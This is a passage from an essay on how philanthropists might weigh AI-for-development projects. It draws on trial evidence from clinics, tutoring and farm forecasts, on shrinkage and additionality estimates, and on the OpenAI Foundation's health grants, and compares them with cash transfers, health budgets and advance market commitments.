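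Evaluators disagree somewhat about the order of the tests. J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* advises funders to match their demands for evidence to the product's stage and not to ask for an impact evaluation too early. IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* recommends measuring impact as soon as the product is shown to work, to set a baseline. Developers can then compare versions using quicker measures, and repeat the impact evaluation once the product has changed enough. The best order depends on how far a funder can trust the quicker measures, and two trials in African clinics give reasons for caution.

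### Better notes, but not clearly healthier patients

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its AI Consult tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, checks a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red light depending on how serious a problem it detects. An earlier study of about 40,000 visits had linked a nearly identical tool to fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested whether patients did better with the tool.

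Between April and July 2025, researchers randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without an AI tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything except the tool. Doctors who reviewed 2,000 sets of notes gave higher marks for diagnosis and treatment plans to the clinicians who had the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group.

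Those raw rates are probably misleading, since the two groups' patients were spread unevenly over the 16 clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported the 23% estimate as a decrease in treatment failures, but there were 102 failures with AI and 94 without. The tool may still help a little, but this trial was too small to show whether it does. Bilal Mateen, a co-author who works for the trial's sponsor, the nonprofit PATH, says in the Michigan Public report that detecting a meaningful difference would take about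 139,000 people.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to judge care with fewer patients. In two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, health workers wrote a care plan for each of 660 patients, got feedback from a language model and revised the plan. A doctor then examined and treated the same patient. After the team fixed a labelling error, the doctor also rated both plans for 491 of the patients, without knowing which was which.

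The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic doctors who saw only the written notes preferred the revised plans. The doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests showed no significant rise in the detection of malaria, urinary infections or anaemia. In the World Bank's edition of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that such tools are "not yet a public health priority" in poorer countries.

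Language models are good at making notes complete and consistent, and a reviewer who never met the patient has to judge the notes mostly by those qualities. The reviewers in Nairobi hadn't met the patients either, so their high marks are weaker evidence than they seem.

The two trials also help show where the failure occurred. In Nairobi, experts judged about 92% of a sample of red-alert advice to be at least mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only a fifth of cases. The advice in Kano was worse. It was about as likely to move a worker's tests and prescriptions away from the doctor's as towards them, and the workers were barely better than chance at identifying the useful suggestions.

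### Who gains from AI advice and tutoring

An application can also harm some people without the average showing it. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, chosen at random, access to a business adviser built on GPT-4. The published version of the paper reports no detectable average effect on revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have gained over 15%. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, and differed in which advice they chose to follow.

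If the groups were equal in size and income, a 10% loss and a 15% gain would average to a 2.5% gain, which a trial of this size could easily miss. A funder could offer the adviser only to successful businesses, but that would leave out the owners who most need help.

Tutoring has produced clearer average gains. Researchers usually report them in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely pupils' scores vary. A gain of 0.25 SD moves a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

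For *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues drew lots to decide which pupil volunteers could join an after-school English programme at nine state schools in Benin City, Nigeria. Over six weeks, the selected pupils could attend twelve 90-minute sessions, where they worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot while a teacher kept them on task. They scored 0.23 standard deviations (SD) higher in English than those not selected, and 0.21 SD higher in the regular exam, which covered the whole year's work.

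De Simone and colleagues equate the programme's results with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. According to *Five recent AI tutoring studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that conversion seems to rest on an estimate that pupils in poorer countries gain only 0.15 to 0.21 SD in literacy per school year. Dividing the pupils' overall gain of 0.31 SD by those figures gives about 1.5 to 2 years, but the overall test included questions on AI and digital skills. The English gain alone converts to 1.1 to 1.5 years, and some of it may have come from up to 18 extra hours of supervised English rather than from the software.

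A newer trial, Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), avoids the problem of extra hours. Researchers took 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 pupils in all, and randomly chose half of the classes to use Google's Gemini model in half of their normal lessons. Google was testing its own product, though it paid an outside firm to write and run the exams. Pupils in the Gemini classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, with a confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

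Stronger pupils gained more in both countries. In Sierra Leone, the effect was 0.195 SD larger for each additional SD in a pupil's starting score. At that rate, a pupil who started one SD below average would gain about 0.06 SD, and one who started one SD above average would gain about 0.45 SD. In Nigeria, girls gained more than boys, which made up for their lower starting scores.

Tests also need to measure what pupils can do without the AI. The Center for Global Development cites a Turkish trial in which pupils who had used a chatbot without safeguards did worse once they lost access to it.

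### Forecasts for farmers

Weather forecasting has the best evidence of any application close to the four invented projects, although much of that evidence comes from forecasts made without AI. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *The value of forecasts*, randomly divided 250 villages in the Indian state of Telangana into three groups. Farmers in the first group received a forecast of when the monsoon would arrive, those in the second were offered insurance against a late monsoon, and those in the third got neither. The forecast used a method published in 2016, before today's AI weather models.

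Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they had expected planted 22% less land. Those who learned they would come earlier planted 21% more and spent 31% more on their farms. Food consumption per person rose by 7% and a combined index of welfare rose by 0.06 SD, but both increases were only just statistically significant. Farm profits did not clearly rise. Farmers who cut back earned about $400 less from their land, although that estimate is imprecise, and floods the forecast did not cover destroyed some of the crops others had planted.

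In 2025 the Indian government sent AI forecasts of the monsoon to about 38 million farmers. The forecasts correctly predicted a pause in the monsoon's progress three weeks in advance. In phone surveys in two states, between 31% and 52% of farmers reported changing their planting decisions, according to Agri Times' *Government pilots AI-based local monsoon forecasting to aid Kharif sowing*. The surveys had no comparison group, so they can't show how many farmers would have changed their plans without the forecasts. The randomised part of the evaluation, described in PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*, compared farmers who got calls and texts with farmers who got texts alone. Because both groups received the forecast, this comparison can measure the effect of adding calls but not the effect of the forecast itself.

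The OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* announces $60 million for six organisations that aim to reach 100 million farmers in three years, and cites the Telangana trial among its evidence. It is reasonable to expect similar benefits from AI forecasts if they are at least as accurate as the one in Telangana, since farmers care about when the rain will come, not how it was predicted. If the programme reaches as many farmers as planned, the grant comes to $0.60 per farmer. In four trials that the Innovation Commission reviewed, farmers gained between $5 and $141 each, so even the lowest of these gains would be about eight times the cost. The Commission's secretariat is based at the University of Chicago, which helped with India's forecasts and is one of the six grantees.

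### What an outcome costs

A funder can turn such results into a cost per unit of outcome, before converting them into a common unit of welfare:

| Application | Cost | Estimated gain | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult in Nairobi | $40 per 1,000 patients | 5 fewer treatment failures (from 13 fewer to 1 more) | $8 per failure avoided, if the estimate is right |
| Copilot tutoring in Nigeria | $100 | 3.2 "equivalent years" of schooling | $31 per equivalent year |
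| AI forecasts in India | $27 per 1,000 farmers | $5,000, if farmers gained as much as in the least successful of the four trials | about half a cent per dollar gained |

The Nairobi figure covers only the fee for using the model. It leaves out the cost of computers, software and training, but also an average saving of $0.15 per patient on antibiotics, which alone exceeded the fee. The Indian figure is low partly because the government already had farmers' phone numbers. FORECASTS costs $5 a farmer for a gain of $10, which is much less benefit per dollar than the real programmes appear to offer.

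### What trials cannot tell a funder

Developers replace their models faster than researchers can publish studies of them. Pupils in Sierra Leone used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three, so the result reflects the use of both models. The Nairobi study used GPT-4o, which was long out of date by the time the results came out in summer 2026, and Agweyu and colleagues treat their findings as a record of a single point in time.

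Old trials are still useful to a funder because they can show whether the model was the main limitation, which is where a better model helps most. In Nairobi, most of the advice was already sound, but clinicians often didn't follow it. In Kano, when Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms that the doctor had recorded, its advice improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'. An AI that questioned patients itself might do far more, but it would be a different product and would need its own trial.

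Results from small pilots may also not hold in wider use. The Nigerian schools all had computer labs, and only 52% of eligible pupils volunteered. A Ghanaian trial of a maths tutor on WhatsApp lost a quarter of its 637 pupils over eight months, so its large gains apply to the pupils who stayed. J-PAL's *AI for social good* cites classroom laptops and clean cookstoves as promising technologies that often disappointed. De Simone and colleagues nevertheless project gains of 1.2 to 2.2 SD from a full year of their programme, assuming that pupils would keep learning as much per session as they did in the first six weeks. The upper figure would exceed the two-SD gain that the psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported in 1984 for one-to-one human tutoring. Expansion can occasionally increase the benefits. Penda's clinics, for example, already audited their care, and worse clinics might have more to gain.

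Some benefits cannot be measured in a trial before the funder has to decide. The Center for Global Development divides possible investments into AI that makes a proven solution cheaper, AI aimed at a known but unsolved problem, and exploration in the hope of finding something unforeseen. FORECASTS belongs in the first category and can be tested before it expands. DEMENTIA DATA belongs in the second. Doctors can run a trial of a new drug once it exists, but no trial can compare the world with and without the dataset over 15 years. A funder can check only the early steps, such as whether laboratories use the data and whether experiments confirm the predictions they draw from it. For OUTBREAKS, researchers could test how quickly the system would have spotted past epidemics, but this would not measure a change in the risk of extinction.

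### Whether researchers are rewarded for evidence

Wilder and Zhou (2025) argue in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* that the shortage of evidence comes partly from how machine learning researchers earn credit. Conferences most clearly reward projects that both invent a new method and put it into use. A researcher may therefore steer a charity towards a problem that calls for a new method, even when a simple tool that its staff could maintain would help more. Once the system is running, the researcher has little reason to find out whether it works.

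Wilder and Zhou want reviewers to give credit for useful work that lacks one of these two features, and to be much stricter about claims of impact. Researchers should publish their plan before collecting data, work out how many participants they need and justify the outcome they measure. They should also be wary of simple before-and-after comparisons. Suppose the share of appointments missed at a clinic was already falling by two percentage points a year, then fell by only one point in the year after the clinic installed AI reminders. A before-and-after comparison would credit the AI with that one-point fall, even though the decline had slowed.

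Wilder and Zhou base their diagnosis on conferences' review criteria. They do not count how many papers test an application's effects, so they show that the incentive exists but not how much damage it does. Rethink Priorities and Miller confirm that good evidence is scarce, but it would be scarce under any incentives when a single trial may need 139,000 patients. Economists and health researchers ran most of the trials above, and they have long had their own reasons to do so. Funders are also paying for more trials. The Wellcome Trust and the Gates and Novo Nordisk foundations support J-PAL's *Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH) initiative*, and J-PAL has used money from Google's philanthropic arm to help launch four randomised trials and four pilots in seven countries. Wilder and Zhou's complaint is therefore more convincing about machine learning conferences than about the whole effort to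 use AI for good. Even so, a few dozen trials would cover only a small part of 450 applications.

### Comparing a tested gain with an untested one

A funder will often have to choose between a modest gain that researchers have measured and a large one that somebody merely predicts. Taking both numbers at face value favours whoever is most optimistic, and ignoring the untested project would rule out anything new. A better method is to pull each estimate towards the average for projects of its kind, and to pull harder when the estimate is less reliable. Statisticians call this shrinkage:

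**adjusted estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × average of its kind**

**w = S² ÷ (S² + E²)**

S is how much the true effects of such projects typically vary, and E is the typical error in this particular estimate. Suppose AI tutors raise scores by 0.10 SD on average, with S also 0.10. Both figures are invented. The confidence interval from Sierra Leone implies an E of about 0.12. Compare that programme with an untested tutor that costs the same, for which the developer predicts a gain of 0.60 SD, with an E of 0.40:

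| | Gemini in Sierra Leone | Untested tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Own estimate | 0.258 | 0.60 |
| w | 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.0144) = 0.41 | 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.16) = 0.06 |
| Adjusted estimate | 0.41 × 0.258 + 0.59 × 0.10 = 0.16 | 0.06 × 0.60 + 0.94 × 0.10 = 0.13 |

The untested tutor looked more than twice as good as the tested programme but now ranks second. The tested programme has also lost over a third of its estimated gain, as we should expect given the size of its trial. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, the smallest effect it could reliably detect was 0.257 SD, almost exactly what Google found. In a trial of that size, an estimate below about 0.23 SD would not have been statistically significant, so the results that people celebrate will tend to be those that chance has inflated.

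The answer depends heavily on S, which measures how much the true effects of tutors vary. If S were 0.40 instead of 0.10, the untested tutor would come out ahead, 0.35 to 0.24. A funder who believes that a few projects are vastly better than the rest should therefore shrink high predictions less. Failed projects often go unpublished, and leaving them out makes the average too high.

The formula works best when effects cluster around an average, but in drug discovery most attempts achieve nothing and a few achieve a great deal. For DEMENTIA DATA, a funder would do better to start from how often similar datasets have led to treatments, then adjust that rate slightly for anything special about this one. If two doublings of income count as one healthy year, DEMENTIA DATA is worth 10,000 healthy years and FORECASTS is worth 5,700. If the chance of success for DEMENTIA DATA were 0.01 instead of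 0.02, its value would fall to 5,000, below that of FORECASTS, and no trial available today could distinguish between those two chances.

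## What would happen anyway, and whether AI is the best means

FORECASTS and DEMENTIA DATA are each given an additionality of 0.5, but a real benefactor has to estimate that number. Many start with a rougher test of how important, neglected and tractable a problem is.

### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Holden Karnofsky developed the test around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the forerunner of Coefficient Giving, according to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt gave the three words definitions that multiply together. The careers charity 80,000 Hours uses them in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, with "scale" for importance and "solvability" for tractability:

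**scale = good done ÷ share of the problem solved**

**solvability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources**

**neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar**

Multiplying a problem's scale, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra dollar. Suppose that eliminating a disease would add 1 million healthy years, and that doubling the research budget would solve a tenth of the problem. If the world spends $100 million a year on it, an extra $10 million raises the budget by 10%. At that rate, this would solve 1% of the problem and add 10,000 healthy years. If the world spends $1 billion, the same $10 million raises the budget by only 1% and adds 1,000 healthy years.

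That tenfold drop assumes that doubling the budget solves a tenth of the problem in both cases. *Against neglectedness*, an essay on these definitions, argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. One reason to agree is that a crowded field has trained staff and working laboratories that a new donor's money can build on. Another is that a field may be empty because nobody can think of anything useful to do there. Anyone who knew all three quantities would also already know the good done per dollar and wouldn't need the test. It is most useful for deciding which problems deserve a closer look.

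In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky rated the importance of these risks as extremely high, their neglectedness as high and their tractability as reasonable, and made them a priority. Such ratings go out of date. He counted only a few organisations working on the problem, but the OpenAI Foundation now includes the safety of AI models among its programmes.

Neglectedness describes a problem, but a benefactor needs to know about a particular grant. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation involving AI systems, comes close to this in its *Assessment Criteria*. It asks how likely it is that very similar work would happen soon without its money, and marks down proposals with significant commercial value. The answer converts directly into a number:

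**additionality = 1 − chance that someone else would have produced the same benefit**

If others would certainly have produced the dataset later, the grant adds only the years of use before then. A dataset that will be useful for 20 years and arrives 4 years sooner because of the grant has an additionality of 4 ÷ 20, or 0.2.

If one foundation pays for a dataset that a second would otherwise have paid for, the second can spend its money on something else, so the effect of the first foundation's grant is whatever the second funds instead. That might be nearly as good as the dataset or much worse. An additionality of 0 would be too low, but a better estimate requires knowing the second foundation's plans.

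### What markets neglect and what they crowd

Much of what markets leave undone is providing public goods and serving poor customers. The last post in the Center for Global Development's series on AI philanthropy lists three more problems that hold back new inventions in particular. Rivals copy the invention and compete away the profit, a few large buyers such as governments bargain the price down, and political pressure limits what a seller can charge in a crisis. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the capacity to make 3 billion vaccine courses a year was worth an estimated $5,800 per course to the world, but buyers paid only $6 to $40 per course, less than 1% of that value.

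Companies have little prospect of recovering the cost of tackling diseases that mainly affect poor people. The series' post on vaccines, also from the Center for Global Development, lists group A streptococcus, which kills about 300,000 people a year in poorer countries, mostly through rheumatic heart disease. No company sells a vaccine against it. Taking a vaccine through early clinical tests alone costs $319 million to $469 million on average, allowing for failures, and the families who most need this one could never pay enough to cover that.

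Companies have little incentive to test old drugs against other diseases. Once a patent expires, any manufacturer can sell the drug, so a company that proves it works against a second disease pays for the whole trial but shares the extra sales with its rivals. A cheap pill that could treat a common disease might therefore go untested against it for decades.

Markets can also put too much effort into a problem. When two companies race to launch near-identical drugs, each can profit by taking customers from the other, but patients gain little from the second drug beyond a lower price. A benefactor who funds a third competitor adds even less. Much the same is true of funding AI tools that businesses are already eager to buy. Aspen Digital's database has ten times as many projects in industry as in hunger, which suggests that developers already want to work on industrial projects.

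### Paying for access to AI

Subsidising poor people's access to AI may achieve little because the price is already falling so fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in maths, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents.

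Suppose an AI service costs $20 per user per year and the people it is meant for can pay $1. The wait until they can afford it is:

**years = ln(price ÷ what users can pay) ÷ ln(yearly fall in price)**

If the price falls 13-fold a year, a 20-fold fall takes ln(20) ÷ ln(13), or about 1.2 years. The price of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first but 4.7-fold a year two years later, and at the slower rate the wait would be 1.9 years. A subsidy therefore gives people the service one to two years earlier. If the service stays useful for ten years, the subsidy's additionality, the share of the benefit that would not have happened anyway, is between 0.12 and 0.19. Free models shorten the head start further. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

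Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. More importantly for a benefactor, the model is often a small part of the total cost. At Penda's clinics in Nairobi, it cost only 4 cents per patient. If tutoring costs $50 per pupil and $10 of that is for the model, a 13-fold fall in the model's price brings the total down to about $41. The other $40, for teachers, devices and electricity, will be just as hard for the school to raise next year.

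Funding a head start can still be worthwhile. A twelve-year-old who gets a good tutor now will have left school before some of the later, cheaper tutors arrive. But the benefactor should count only the pupils who gain from the one or two years of head start, not every pupil who will ever use the product.

### When AI is not what is missing

Cheap AI adds little if something else limits the result. Computer scientists have a formula for this, Amdahl's law:

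**overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)**

Here p is the share of the work that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a new drug takes 12 years, including two spent choosing a target and designing a molecule. AI that does this part ten times faster would cut the total to 10.2 years, and infinitely fast AI would cut it to 10.

Scientists' own accounts are consistent with this. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, points out that the survey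 recruited scientists through online panels, so frequent users of AI may be overrepresented.

A longer backlog of hypotheses could be useful if it gives scientists better ideas to choose from. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu says the study did not examine the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth testing. Nearly half of the scientists said that AI encouraged safer, more incremental projects in their own work. If so, part of the backlog consists of ideas that would teach little even if tested.

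Among scientists who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. How hard checking is depends on the field. A computer can check a mathematical proof, which helps explain why AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics, but someone has to make a predicted protein in a laboratory and test it in a living system. The Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that automated laboratories can mostly run some chemistry experiments, but that work with animals is much harder to automate.

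*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, examined over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. Of those surveyed, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. They may well be right, but they had signed up for a ChatGPT research plan, so they were unlikely to be sceptical about AI.

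These bottlenecks may not be permanent. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* expects physical research to have advanced proportionally less than digital work by 2030, which would create a strong incentive to speed it up. AI can also help by improving the choice of what to test, even if no experiment gets faster. About 90% of drug candidates fail in clinical trials. If better predictions raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, companies would need to test five candidates per approved drug instead of ten. This would probably matter much more than saving two years on design.

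Sometimes a cure already exists and the difficulty is getting it to patients, which a better drug-design model would not solve. The OpenAI Foundation has given $100 million to raise cure rates for hepatitis C, starting in four American states. In Fierce Healthcare's *Common Health Coalition secures $100M from OpenAI Foundation*, Alabama's state health officer says a cure exists for most people but the state cannot always reach those who lack a diagnosis or care.

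### The OpenAI Foundation and Alzheimer's disease

The OpenAI Foundation chose Alzheimer's for its first science programme, announced in April 2026. Trefethen's *AI for Alzheimer's* gives three reasons. The disease is a huge burden on patients and the relatives who care for them, it is getting worse as populations age, and its complexity suits AI. Death rates at any given age have fallen for heart disease, infections and some cancers, but there has been no similar progress against Alzheimer's. Genes, misfolded proteins, inflammation and other causes seem to interact over decades in an organ that is hard to study. Trefethen hopes that AI can make sense of the different kinds of data on these causes together.

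The first two reasons concern importance and the third concerns tractability. Neglectedness is missing from the list, although Trefethen says that the grants should complement existing work. The foundation planned more than $100 million in grants to six research institutions, for five kinds of work. The last column of the table applies the arguments about markets above:

| Work | What the foundation supports | Would companies pay for it? |
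|---|---|---|
| Causal map | Experiments on lab-grown brain tissue, used to train models of how risk factors combine | Only in part, since the researchers can share what they find |
| Drug design | Molecules designed with AI, then tested in cells, tissues and animals | Often, because they can patent a new molecule |
| Open datasets | Data on drug activity and on how the disease progresses | Rarely, because rivals could use them free |
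| Biomarkers | Signs in the blood and elsewhere that track the disease | In part, since they can sell a test |
| Off-patent treatments | Trials of old or unpatented treatments | Hardly ever |

One objection is that Alzheimer's research is already crowded. Rich patients, ageing countries and drug companies all want a treatment, and whoever finds one will make a fortune. Researchers have tested over 100 Alzheimer's drugs in clinical trials since 2000, and nearly all of them failed or had unwanted side effects. Trefethen treats this record as a reason to try a new approach. It could equally be a reason to expect another failure, particularly if what researchers lack is decades of observations of living brains.

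The best reply is that the foundation need not fund the same things as drug companies. Lithium orotate, for example, reversed signs of the disease and restored memory in mice. Trefethen lists it and an off-patent shingles vaccine among treatments that have suggestive evidence behind them but that companies have no incentive to test further. A trial of either could have an additionality close to 1, even if companies spend billions on new molecules. The same goes for open data, because no single laboratory has enough reason to pay for data that all of them can use.

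This reply works for the third and last rows of the table and partly for the first and fourth, but not for drug design, where the foundation comes closest to doing what companies would do anyway. Trefethen does not say how the money is divided among the five, so the programme as a whole could be highly or only moderately additional.

### Public data for health

The foundation's second science programme starts from neglectedness. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) argue that some datasets of enormous public value may never exist because no single institution has enough incentive or capacity to pay for them. As in the bottleneck argument, they also expect many of the remaining breakthroughs against disease to need new observations as well as better models. Their precedent is AlphaFold2, the AI system that transformed protein structure prediction and was trained on a public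 collection, the Protein Data Bank.

The first grants total more than $125 million. One project, OpenADMET, will produce data on how the body absorbs and distributes small molecules, and run open competitions to predict this behaviour. Another, CTD Commons, will try to acquire and publish the regulatory files of failed or shelved drugs. These files contain animal test results, manufacturing details and letters from the regulator, little of which appears in published papers. A company has no reason to tell its rivals why its drug failed, so those rivals may repeat the mistake.

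The foundation looks for data that are connected, scarce or direct, and expects most datasets to have one or two of these qualities. Connected data follow biology across several steps instead of just one. A project at the University of North Carolina (UNC) shows the value of direct data. Designers of personalised cancer vaccines usually sequence a tumour to predict which targets appear on its cells, because measuring the targets themselves is difficult and expensive. The UNC team will measure the targets across hundreds of tumours, along with how strongly patients' immune systems react. ABC7's *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research* (2026) puts the grant at $40 million, nearly a third of the programme.

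The crowding objection applies less to public data than to the Alzheimer's programme, but the additionality of public data is still below 1. Drug companies could form a club to share the cost of data they all need. A government research agency might also pay eventually, in which case the foundation's funding would have made the data available only a few years sooner.

DEMENTIA DATA is an open dataset of this kind, and its rank depends on just this point. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a group of companies would have produced the same data. Additionality falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the project's value becomes:

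1,000,000 healthy years × 0.02 × 0.2 = 4,000 healthy years

DEMENTIA DATA was worth 10,000 before, and FORECASTS is worth about 5,700. The two projects are worth the same when DEMENTIA DATA has an additionality of about 0.29, and few people could say with confidence whether a real dataset's additionality is above or below that.

The benefactor should be equally suspicious of FORECASTS, because India's government already sends out AI forecasts and others may follow. If FORECASTS also had an additionality of 0.2, it would be worth only 2,300 healthy years, and DEMENTIA DATA would lead again.

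### Health budgets, vaccines and cash instead

FORECASTS costs $5 per farmer and gives each an expected benefit of $4, after allowing for failure and for what would have happened anyway. A benefactor with AI wealth could instead give each farmer the $5 in cash. This would do more good than the AI project unless sending the money costs $1 or more per farmer.

Much of the case for these indirect benefits comes from the Center for Global Development's series, whose contributors disagree about what to fund. In the opening post, *We Can Spend $50 Billion a Year Effectively*, Rachel Glennerster and Leah Rosenzweig recommend proven programmes run by organisations that are already large. The vaccine post calls for more research on diseases of the poor and a faster rollout of existing vaccines. *New AI Philanthropy Should Fund Country Health Partnerships, Not Just Interventions* proposes giving the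 money to governments, and the final post recommends promising to pay for inventions that do not yet exist.

| Proposal | Cost | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| "Graduation" programmes, which give very poor people livestock, coaching and savings | $250 a person | $1.30 to $4.30 of extra consumption per dollar in most settings |
| Treating severe wasting in children | $450 million a year | 10 million children treated each year, within five years |
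| Catch-up teaching for children who cannot read | $2.5–3.5 billion, then $600 million a year | Every such child in school reached, at under $10 each per year |
| Cash for carers who bring babies for vaccination in northern Nigeria | $146 per vaccinated infant | One life saved per $4,500 |
| Health budgets of six to ten low-income countries | $2.5 billion a year | 12.5 million DALYs averted a year, at about $200 each |
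| Promised payments for inventions | $10–12 billion, once | $39 per DALY averted for a test for sepsis in newborns; other returns vary |

The country partnerships post acknowledges that bed nets avert a DALY for less than $200, but it objects to programmes that earmark money for one disease, because they cannot switch to something better and their services may collapse when the donor leaves. A hypothetical clinic offering the four best treatments across all diseases would avert 117 DALYs per $1,000, compared with 52 for one offering the four best HIV treatments. The post therefore also proposes spending $50 million a year to help governments decide which treatments to pay for.

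The argument about flexibility is sound, but the numbers should be treated with caution. At 117 DALYs per $1,000, the ideal clinic averts a DALY for about $9, so the typical low-income health system, at $200, pays more than 20 times as much. Better spending choices could close some of that gap, but a donor who adds money before those choices improve will pay closer to $200. Estimates for individual countries range from $78 to $695. The post also says that its total allows for diminishing returns, but $2.5 billion divided by $200 is exactly 12.5 million, which leaves no allowance for them. It caps support at half of each government's existing health spending, so the chosen countries would have to spend at least $5 billion themselves, about 42% of all low-income governments' health spending. The post's author discloses having managed the organisation on which the advisory programme is modelled.

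Even with generous room for error, these programmes compare well with the invented ones. The next table shows what $10 million would buy if a healthy year is worth two doublings of income, except that the vaccination row uses GiveWell's weights for deaths of newborns and five-year-olds:

| Use of $10 million | Healthy years, or equivalent |
|---|---|
| DEMENTIA DATA, additionality 0.2 | 4,000 |
| FORECASTS | 5,700 |
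| $5 in cash for each of 2 million farmers, before delivery costs | 7,200 |
| DEMENTIA DATA, additionality 0.5 | 10,000 |
| Low-income health budgets at $200 per DALY | 50,000 |
| Vaccination incentives at $4,500 per life | 80,000–130,000 |

The health budget figure is based on the whole gift adding to existing health spending, but governments might respond by spending less of their own money. If half of the gift replaced their spending, and the money they saved achieved nothing of value, the gift would still provide 25,000 healthy years, more than either AI project.

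Real AI projects can do much better than the invented ones. If the foundation's forecasting grants cost $0.60 per farmer, as planned, and raise a $1,000 annual income by even $5, a healthy-year equivalent costs about $170. That is slightly better than the health budgets, before discounting either for benefits that would have happened anyway. Many AI projects will do less good per dollar than the best ordinary use of the same money, but a few cheap ones with wide reach will do at least as much, so a benefactor should make this comparison for each project.

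### Promising to pay for results

With an advance market commitment, a funder can pay for an invention without choosing who will make it. The funder describes a product, such as a vaccine that meets a certain standard and suits poor countries, and signs a binding promise to buy it or subsidise its price. Any company that meets the standard can claim the money. Statecraft's *How to Shape a Market* explains that without such a promise, companies fear paying for research and factories only to find the market less profitable than they had hoped. It credits the economist Michael Kremer with doing much to develop the idea.

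The first large commitment, for pneumococcal vaccines, began in 2009 with $1.5 billion from five governments and the Gates Foundation. By 2020 the vaccines it supported had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. That is about $2,100 per life saved, but this figure leaves out what others paid for the vaccines and assumes that none of these children would have been vaccinated without the commitment. If half would have been vaccinated anyway, the subsidy cost about $4,300 per additional life saved. The Center for Global Development does not estimate what would have happened without the commitment.

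Its final post lists similar promises that funders could make. The largest returns are for broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, where a $3.5 billion commitment would bring over $1,000 of benefit per dollar. It also lists prizes for showing that an existing drug works against a new disease, at $30–50 million each for neglected diseases and about $1 billion each for diseases common in America. The OpenAI Foundation wants to fill the same gap with trials of off-patent drugs, but the prizes would pay only for success. The post's author, who directs the group that designed these schemes, warns that the returns are not comparable with one another because the underlying studies measure different things.

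If nobody succeeds, the funder pays nothing, but it has had to keep billions of dollars available for years when the money could have done good elsewhere. The method also requires the funder to know what it wants, so it would suit a new malaria vaccine much better than an attempt to find out what causes Alzheimer's. Ordinary research grants make more sense for that.

### What only some funders can do

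The best argument for direct benefits is that some benefactors can provide them unusually cheaply. An AI company has early access to its own models, engineers who understand them and computing power at cost. Suppose a research project would produce 6,000 healthy years and needs computing that costs an outsider $5 million but the company only $1 million. The outsider would pay $833 per healthy year and should probably fund a health budget instead, while the company would pay $167 and should probably go ahead.

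This argument applies better to OpenAI than to the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation's wealth consists mostly of shares, and once it sells them it can spend the money on bed nets as easily as on datasets. The foundation may have better judgement about which datasets would be useful for AI, and may be willing to pay for them when few other funders are. Some of its money goes to neither science nor the cheapest ways to save lives, including $50 million for 163 American nonprofits, announced in the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).

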